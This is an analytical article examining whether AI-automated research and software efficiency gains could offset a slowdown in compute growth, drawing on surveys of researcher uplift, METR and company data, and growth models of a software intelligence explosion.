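Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to new post-training methods. Most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024, made extra post-training far more valuable. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $2 million of post-training could give the same performance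 after only $20 million of pre-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, more compute for each one, and more high-quality practice tasks. With competitors already ahead in coding, OpenAI chose a smaller model that it could finish sooner.

Like GPT-5, most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. One of them, OpenAI's o3, had a time horizon of 121 minutes, versus 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4. With ε at 0.454, tripling compute would make the horizon only 1.6 times as long, so software would account for roughly a 20-fold increase. Some of that increase falls within the easy stretch Fithian found between two and 30 minutes, but the gain is still much too large for training compute to explain.

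Better methods can more than replace growth in the final training run for a short period, but they did so while research budgets were still growing. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute, most of it outside final runs, nearly doubled in 2025 to about $9 billion. In the proportional model, better methods come from experiment compute, so GPT-5 is consistent with it. A fall in investment would shrink the budget for experiments as well as for final runs.

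The saving was also partly a one-off. By one estimate, developers were increasing compute for reasoning methods tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning compute that began at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and any further increase would require a larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to start growing again with GPT-6. Developers could repeat this shift if they found another use of compute as small and neglected as post-training was in 2024, but they can't count on finding one.

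### Chinese developers under export controls

US export controls limit Chinese companies' access to the best AI chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

A shortage of compute is different from a slowdown in its growth. In the proportional model, a developer that always has 7% of its rival's compute improves just as fast but stays behind by the time compute takes to grow 14-fold, which is about 21 months at 4.5x a year. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months, less than this calculation suggests, although a comparison of two sites is only a rough guide to whole companies' compute.

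Chinese developers' skill at saving compute, as with DeepSeek-V3, probably explains part of the difference. They can also learn from companies that have more compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* raises distillation and talent as two ways they might keep up with the frontier. Published research, or just knowing that a method works, also saves them experiments. Z.ai and MiniMax spent a larger share of their R&D compute on final training runs than OpenAI did in 2024. That would make sense if other companies had already done some of the exploring, but three companies are too few to establish it.

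This borrowing makes the Chinese record weak evidence about a general slowdown, because a follower's software efficiency depends partly on the leader's experiment compute. A single company that slowed its investment could copy its rivals, so it would probably fall behind by less than the proportional model implies. But if investment slowed everywhere, the leading developers would run fewer experiments and make fewer discoveries for anyone to copy.

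## How much does AI speed up AI research today?

AI now makes staff at the leading AI companies considerably more productive, but estimates of their uplift (the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's or engineer's output) range from about 1.4x to 12x. Much of the spread comes from differences in what people measure. An engineer who writes code four times as fast may produce only twice as much useful work, and the company's models may improve only slightly faster as a result. Of these effects, only faster model improvement can offset slower growth in compute, and it is the hardest to measure.

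### What researchers report

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The survey focused on how much more value they produced with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. The two can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand. AI saves a lot of time on that task, but the researcher might never have bothered with a dashboard without it, so the gain in value may be small.

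The median estimates of extra value were between 1.4x and 2x, compared with 1.3x a year earlier. The median estimate of speed was 3x, according to a summary of the survey by ClawdBytes (2026).

Staff at AI companies report larger gains. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the work, such as dashboards, that they took on only because they had AI. Anthropic still thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought the question through. METR (2026) objected to a similar staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, for reasons including its sample size, its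 framing, and how badly people usually judge how much AI helps them.

By October, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated their uplift at around 12x in informal Slack polls. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate from a few months before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

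OpenAI surveyed 101 people in its research organisation, and the median respondent would have accepted losing 40% of their team or 30% of its compute for three months to keep access to the best coding agents, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. If 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, the uplift is about 1.7x, well below the multiples that Anthropic's staff report. The question was hypothetical, but people may judge the loss of a colleague more reliably than how long a task would have taken without AI.

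### What happened in controlled trials

Self-reports deserve this much suspicion because of a 2025 METR trial. Experienced open-source developers worked on some tasks with AI and on others without it. They were 19% slower with AI, yet believed it had made them faster. Coding tools have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is only of historical interest, but people may be no better at judging their own speed now than they were then.

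METR started a second trial but could not complete it. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, points out that METR considers the data too compromised for a reliable result, although some posts have credited the trial with finding an 18% productivity gain. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's reasons. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and if those developers gain the most from it, the trial would underestimate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. Some developers ran several agents at once, so METR couldn't tell how much time they spent on each task.

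The refusals show how much developers value AI, but the developers in the first trial liked it too. METR (2026) plans to try shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, as well as better questionnaires and records of how developers work. Until one of these succeeds, no controlled trial measures the uplift from current coding agents.

Cunningham and colleagues combine the first trial with Anthropic's March poll to estimate how quickly uplift has grown. They assume uplift was about zero in February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent Claude Code, and accept the reported 4x for the sake of argument. Over that period Anthropic's models gained 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and 4<sup>1/16</sup> is 1.09, so each point raised productivity by about 9%. In their model, acceleration becomes self-sustaining at 15% per point. They expect the gain per point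 to be rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### What company records show

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their value. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years.

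Anthropic also tested how well its models choose the next step in an investigation. Its researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions when a person took a detour, such as pursuing the wrong explanation for a crashed training run. They gave models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which had access to how the session turned out, compared each answer with what the person had done. It rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model as better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

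The 64% figure does not show that the model has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong. In a second set of 127 moments when the person had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because every model was tested on the same moments.

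OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of how its researchers use AI, estimates that by mid-August agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, puts the October figure at 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. Without human help, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

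Success depended heavily on the kind of work.

| Task | Share that agents completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The tasks near the bottom of the table matter a great deal for efficiency. Recent models get much of their practice in training environments, and better serving code lets a company run more copies of a model on the same chips. Some of the rise in the success rate since March may also have come from researchers learning which tasks agents do well and delegating more of those, which would raise the rate even if the models hadn't improved.

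The agents look less capable in these records than in METR's time horizons. OpenAI's agents succeed at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, so the tasks they complete half the time are at most a few hours long, whereas the best recent models manage about a working week on METR's test. Naam finds a larger gap at 80% reliability. There, the task length is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for vague instructions and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's data give figures 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and someone who knows the code well might need as little as a tenth of that time. The rest is probably because real work is much messier than a test that a computer can grade.

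People still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas in two recent models came from, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) summarises the answers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers in pre-training credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the main ideas to people. The change in pre-training was fast, but the evidence for it is the recollections of a few researchers.

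### Efficiency gains that AI found itself

When an agent makes a program run faster, the saving is easy to measure without relying on people's estimates of their own productivity. The best-known early example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the models then build on the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. It also made an operation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

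Those savings are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but they are small next to the normal pace of software progress. At 3x a year, training becomes about 0.3% more efficient every day, so a 1% saving amounts to a little over three days of progress. To double the pace, AI would have to find savings of that size twice a week.

Models have since become much better at this kind of work. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. A 52-fold saving is unlikely in real training runs, because engineers have already optimised that code, whereas the test's starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement. Comparing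 models with each other, or with a person on the same task, is more meaningful than the size of the speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues also find, from recent system cards (the documents that companies publish about new models), that models generally beat people who have eight to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but fail most complex debugging problems.

Agents can also do well on a research question with a clear score. In April 2026, Anthropic asked a group of them to find ways for a weaker model to reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size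 models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

The results are less impressive where people have already searched hard for improvements. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (Tom Cunningham, Manish Shetty and two co-authors, July 2026) measured how much agents could improve the training of NanoGPT, the small model in the speedrun competition, as they spent more money. Their gains levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run. OpenAI's median researcher now uses $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, so one person could spend that much in a couple of days.

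Cunningham and Shetty had earlier proposed an "apple-picking" model of AI research, in which autonomous contributions quickly run into diminishing returns. The possible improvements to a program are like apples hanging at different heights. An agent soon picks everything within its reach, and after that, more time or more copies of the same agent add little. A more capable model can reach higher, and so can a person with a new idea, who may also leave the agent with more to pick.

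This would explain why the agents did so well on the supervision problem, where few people had worked before them, and levelled off on NanoGPT, where contestants had been looking for savings since 2024. If it is right, each new model would bring efficiency gains quickly at first and then more slowly, and progress would hold its pace through a slowdown in compute only if better models kept arriving. Companies could not get the same effect by running more copies of the models they have. But the evidence comes from one small training task, and the models in use by late 2026 are better than those available in July.

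### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

Writing code is only part of research. If a researcher spends half their time coding and AI makes that half eight times as fast, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or 56%, of the original time, a speed-up of 1.8x. Even if coding took no time, the speed-up would be only 2x. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole system.

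Companies have already seen this effect. At Anthropic, engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, and staff come up with far more projects than the company can pursue. AI has taken over some of the reviewing. Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. In its September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output.

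Experiments also need compute, which AI labour doesn't supply. OpenAI's researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August, but the company's compute had also grown a lot, so it's unclear how much agents contributed. In the version of the compute-slowdown model that includes staff, research labour has an exponent of 0.67, so doubling it raises the input to research by only 59%.

The survey of OpenAI staff gives another estimate of the exponents. If losing 40% of the team is as bad as losing 30% of its compute, and the exponents add up to one, they are about 0.41 for labour and 0.59 for compute. With those exponents, the agents multiply a team's research output by only about 1.2, even though they make its labour 1.7 times as productive. This is a rough inference from two median answers, and cutting compute for three months may be unusually disruptive to experiments already under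 way. The table shows how much each level of uplift would speed up research with each exponent.

| Uplift in research labour | Research speed-up, labour exponent 0.67 | Research speed-up, labour exponent 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x (low end of METR's survey) | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| 2x (high end of METR's survey) | 1.6x | 1.3x |
| 4x (Anthropic's poll, March) | 2.5x | 1.8x |
| 12x (Anthropic's polls, October) | 5.3x | 2.8x |

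If the 12x were real and applied to all of Anthropic's research, its software progress should have become several times as fast.

### Has AI progress become faster?

AI capabilities began improving faster in 2024, but probably not because AI was contributing to research. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the measures, the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, had clearly accelerated. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Reasoning models appeared before coding agents were widely used, so new training methods explain the acceleration better than AI labour does.

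The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, a setting that developers haven't trained them for. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, so it could have missed a modest change.

The best evidence of a later acceleration is METR's assessment of Anthropic. It found that the company's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's staff studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount, and interviewed about 15 employees. They judged that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams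 Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. They think other causes mattered more in late 2025.

The 1.9x estimate depends on which models METR counts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The latest unreleased models make that less likely because they continue the faster trend. Counting them also raised the estimate from the 1.7x that Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

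Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. With models from all developers included, METR gets 1.4x. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two of METR's possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make the rise since then look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

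METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that its index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. The baseline probably matters, because METR's begins in March 2024, half a year before the first reasoning models, and so mixes a slow period with a faster one. OpenAI's own version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for the best models since late 2024, when reasoning models were already available, so OpenAI's pace is only 17% faster. The two indices may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that much of the apparent doubling at Anthropic could come from a slow starting period, or from Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

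Outsiders can't settle the matter because, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much, and he worries that publishing the details would help other companies go faster.

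In this case, the private evidence pointed to more acceleration than the public evidence. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had accelerated its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

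Higher spending is the main rival explanation. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because companies have also been spending more on other things. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This spending is hard to classify because it is an extra input, as the economists argue, but also how AI speeds up research. The distinction becomes important if budgets stop growing, because a company would then have to take compute from its experiments or its customers to run more agents.

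OpenAI has also published how well its models predict text after pre-training alone, a measure of progress that doesn't depend on benchmarks. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from a better result for the very large GPT-4.5. It has improved quickly since GPT-5.3. The timing is consistent with AI agents speeding up research, but larger training runs could have produced the same pattern. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little suitable text to test on.

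Revenue is weaker evidence of a speedup. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that combined revenue at the leading companies grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8x in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic's about 10x, so combined growth would have sped up simply because Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

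A speed-up of around 1.4x in overall progress, mostly due to AI, fits this evidence best. It matches METR's figure for all developers and Ord's estimate for Anthropic, and it lies between the 1.9x from Anthropic's index and the small difference at OpenAI.

### From faster progress to faster software

If training compute kept growing at its old rate, any acceleration in capabilities must have come from software. Software produced only part of the earlier progress, so it must have sped up by more than capabilities did. In the earlier illustration, software contributed 42% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, so software progress would have to become 1.9 times as fast for the total to grow 1.4 times as fast.

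The table repeats this calculation for METR's main estimates and compares the results with what would be needed to offset a fall in compute growth to 1.4x a year. It assumes that capability scores rise steadily with the logarithm of effective compute.

| | Software speed-up, if 3x a year before | Software speed-up, if 10x a year before |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities improve 1.1 times as fast | 1.2 | 1.2 |
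| Capabilities improve 1.4 times as fast | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Capabilities improve 1.9 times as fast | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Needed for an offset, if software gains don't depend on scale | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Needed for an offset, if half of them do | 3.4 | 2.5 |

With a 1.4x speed-up, software may already be improving almost fast enough to offset the slowdown in the easier case, but not in the harder one. With a 1.9x speed-up, it would be improving almost fast enough in both. If AI is responsible for only 80% of the acceleration and the rest is temporary, the lasting software speed-up at a rate of 3x a year would be 1.8x instead of 1.9x, or 2.7x instead of 3.1x.

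An offset in this sense would restore the pace of progress from before October 2025. Developers and investors have since become used to faster progress, and a fall in compute growth would still slow it. The companies also achieved these speed-ups while their compute was growing several-fold a year, which gave them more chips for both the agents and the agents' experiments.

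## How long could self-improvement sustain progress on fixed compute?

As software becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more automated researchers, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. How long progress lasts on fixed compute depends on whether the number of automated researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with a company that has enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double software efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the one before, the second takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third takes 18, which four researchers write in 4.5 months. Progress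 slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. If each doubling instead requires only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the company could get through any number of doublings within eight months.

### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation behind the compute-slowdown model in 1995. Most economic models of self-improvement use it too, with total research effort R in place of experiment compute:

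dA/dt = θ × A<sup>1−β</sup> × R<sup>λ</sup>

As before, A is software efficiency, β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find, and λ sets how much extra effort speeds up research. λ is below 1 if people or AI systems working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. θ is a constant. The ratio λ/β is r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The number of automated researchers is proportional to software efficiency, so R rises in step with A. Substituting A for R and dividing by A gives

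growth rate of A = constant × A<sup>λ−β</sup>

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and each gain speeds up further software progress. If r is 1, progress continues at a constant rate. If r is below 1, progress slows over time. In the example with the papers, r is 0.63 when each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and 1.7 when it takes 1.5 times as many.

If r is above 1, the equation reaches infinite efficiency at a finite date. Real software efficiency must have some limit, so r has to fall eventually. Even an r above 1 may not be enough for efficiency to grow this fast if a fast-growing number of researchers can't all work usefully at once, as Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

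### What a fading loop could do

A feedback loop with r below 1 can still offset a slowdown for a time. For example, suppose software has been improving 3x a year when AI takes over all the research, and that this makes progress four times as fast on a logarithmic scale, or 81x a year. Suppose also that the number of chips is fixed, λ is 0.7 and β is 1, so r is 0.7. The growth rate is then proportional to A<sup>−0.3</sup>, so it halves each time efficiency rises tenfold.

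Software progress would stay above twice its old rate, roughly what is needed to offset the lost growth in compute, for about nine months. It would stay above its old rate for about 2.3 years. By then software would be about 100 times as efficient, a gain that would have taken 4.2 years at the old rate.

The table compares this case with one in which r is 1.2 (λ is still 0.7, and β is 0.58). Speeds are multiples of the old rate.

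| Years after automation | Speed, r = 0.7 | Efficiency gain, r = 0.7 | Speed, r = 1.2 | Efficiency gain, r = 1.2 | Efficiency gain at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1x | 4.0 | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 5x | 5.4 | 13x | 1.7x |
| 1 | 1.7 | 16x | 8.2 | 470x | 3x |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 38x | 17 | 285,000x | 5.2x |
| 2 | 1.1 | 74x | Past the infinite point | Past the infinite point | 9x |
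| 3 | 0.8 | 207x | Past the infinite point | Past the infinite point | 27x |

The two cases are quite similar for the first few months. After a year, software in one case is improving less than twice as fast as it used to, while in the other it is improving eight times as fast.

Comparing the speed of progress slightly understates how long efficiency gains could make up for lost compute growth, because the early burst also adds to total progress. If compute had been growing 4.5x a year and stopped growing completely, effective compute in the fading case would stay above its old path for about 15 months.

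A bigger initial speed-up would add little time, because faster research uses up the easier improvements sooner. If progress became eight times as fast instead of four, it would stay above twice its old rate for 1.1 years. Even with an unlimited initial speed-up, this period would not exceed 1.5 years. The eightfold speed-up would still produce a larger efficiency gain, 100-fold in those 1.1 years compared with tenfold in the first nine months of the original case.

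How quickly the loop fades also depends on λ and β separately. If both were half as large, r would still be 0.7, but the loop would take twice as long to fade. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a median of 0.3 for the equivalent of λ, after allowing for a fixed supply of experiment compute. With that value and the same r, software progress would stay above twice its old rate for about 1.8 years instead of nine months. Past growth rates can be used to estimate only the ratio of λ to β, so even a precise estimate of r would leave the duration uncertain.

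Eth and Davidson work through a similar case with r at 0.7. The first doubling of software capacity after automation takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer, so capacity grows about 30-fold in ten months. They compare this very roughly with how much the best AI systems now improve in a year from hardware and software combined. Progress slows substantially in later years.

### If compute still grows slowly

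Even with flat spending, compute would keep growing for years. When AI does all the research, research effort is proportional to software efficiency times the compute that runs the researchers. If compute grows steadily and r is below 1, software progress no longer fades to nothing. It settles at

growth of software efficiency = r/(1 − r) × growth of compute

with both growth rates on a logarithmic scale. Effective compute then grows 1/(1 − r) times as fast as compute alone.

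In the illustration with r at 0.7, if compute grew 1.4x a year, software progress would stay above twice its old rate for about a year and above its old rate for 4.5 years. Software progress would eventually settle at 2.2x a year. The table shows how fast effective compute would grow in the long run for different values of r. To match the pace in the earlier illustration, it would have to grow 13.5x a year.

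| r | Effective compute per year, if compute grows 1.4x | Effective compute per year, if compute grows 1.6x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0x | 2.6x |
| 0.7 | 3.1x | 4.8x |
| 0.83 | 7.2x | 16x |
| 0.87 | 13x | 37x |

A software intelligence explosion requires r above 1, but a lasting offset to slower investment growth requires an r of only about 0.87 if compute grows 1.4x a year. An r of 0.82 is enough if compute grows 1.6x a year, which is roughly what the consensus forecast for hyperscaler spending implies for the end of the decade.

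This is the most favourable version of the calculation, since it assumes that AI has fully automated research and that researchers are the only input. The result is also very sensitive to r. Raising r from 0.7 to 0.87 more than quadruples the yearly growth factor, and no estimate of r is nearly that precise.

### How large is r?

The best data on r come from Stockfish, a chess program. Its developers test each proposed change and record how much stronger it makes the program. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measures research effort by the number of tests. It estimates r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the data don't rule out a value above 1.

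Epoch AI studied four other kinds of software, but with much weaker data: only an average rate of improvement over several years and a count of the people publishing research for each. The central estimates were 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. All four are above 1, but none is statistically distinguishable from it. Tadepalli lists a newer estimate by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

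These figures are high by the standards of other research. Economists have estimated r at about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated the analysis. Software seems to respond unusually well to extra research, which is why a self-sustaining loop is plausible.

But the number of AI researchers that fit on a chip depends on how efficiently they run, whereas the computer vision estimate measures training efficiency and the reinforcement learning estimate measures how much data a system needs. Past researchers also had more computing power every year, so adding researchers without adding chips may achieve less than the estimates imply. Eth and Davidson put r at roughly 1 to 4 based on the historical evidence, but lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stays constant.

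Davidson and his colleague Thomas Houlden later made the adjustments one at a time, starting from the estimate for computer vision.

| Adjustment | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training produces more capable researchers as well as more of them | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware to develop methods for | 1.7 |
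| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden use a median of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Their first two adjustments nearly triple r and their last three cut it by 70%, so the result depends heavily on judgement. For example, they double r to account for more capable researchers. Small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 instead of 2 would reduce the final figure to about 1.0. They get a value between 1 and 2 when they count only efficiency gains, not capability improvements, but this value doesn't include the later reductions for fixed hardware.

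Tadepalli's October 2026 estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. It divides the growth rate of efficiency, mostly in running models (about 2.5x a year), by the growth rate of research effort, measured by staff at the leading AI companies (about 2.4x a year). Cunningham and colleagues use 3x a year for research effort to cover compute as well as people, which would lower the ratio to 0.84.

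Tadepalli doesn't assume full automation, and finds that a software intelligence explosion also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. If efficiency improves but AI still can't do some essential tasks, the people doing those tasks limit overall progress. If AI learns to do more tasks but efficiency doesn't improve, a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover a growing amount of work.

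To check the second condition, Tadepalli looked at how long people take on the tasks in METR's test. The distribution of these times suggests that each doubling of AI's time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. On this measure, AI is improving more than three times as fast as the condition requires, and the condition holds in 85% of simulations. The efficiency condition holds in 56%, and both hold in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are noisy and come from different years, and the model leaves out experiment compute.

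The evidence therefore puts r close to 1, but it can't establish whether r is above or below 1. This leaves open whether an explosion would occur. The evidence is somewhat more encouraging about whether efficiency gains could offset slower investment growth, because an r slightly below 1 would also be enough for that if compute kept growing slowly.

### Forethought's simulations

Davidson and Houlden used their estimate of r to simulate what would happen after AI fully automates AI research. They define full automation as the point when AI could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, all thinking 30 times as fast. In the simulation, the compute for running these copies and for experiments stays fixed.

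Davidson and Houlden first estimated how much this would initially speed up software progress. Five AI researchers' direct estimates for AI progress as a whole implied that software progress would become about 10 times as fast. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the total was 28 times. The growth model gave 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easiest improvements.

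The simulations also limit how efficient software can become. By one estimate, a person's lifetime learning takes the equivalent of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If training the first AI able to automate research takes 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, software could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. Human learning is probably far from the limit itself, because people see little data for the size of their brains and spend much of their time on things unrelated to AI research. Davidson and Houlden therefore allow for gains of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, a range they call a massive uncertainty. Even the low end, a million-fold gain, is far beyond the 100-fold gain that Epoch AI has measured for models at GPT-2's level. In the simulations, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software efficiency and reaches zero at the limit, so even a loop that starts by accelerating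 eventually slows.

| Amount of AI progress at the recent pace | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so three years of overall progress in these simulations means six years of software progress. The results barely changed when they accounted for the time needed to train each new model. When AI sped up research gradually over five years instead of all at once, the chance of ten years of progress in a single year rose to 32%, mainly because software started further from its limits and with a higher r.

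If half of progress comes from compute growth, software has to improve twice as fast to make up for losing it. The simulations assume an initial software speed-up of 2 to 32 times, so nearly all of them begin with the loss offset. Because this follows from the assumptions, it isn't evidence that an offset would happen, but the simulations can help show how long one would last.

With the median speed-up of 8 and the median λ, software progress would stay above twice its recent rate for about a year if r were 0.7, and for less than four months if r were 0.4. Both periods would be slightly shorter if r fell along the way. They are short because Forethought assumes that software, measured by how much research it can do, has recently doubled every three months, so each year of progress uses up many of the easier improvements. About 60% of the simulations start with r above 1, and in those the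 speed-up grows before it fades.

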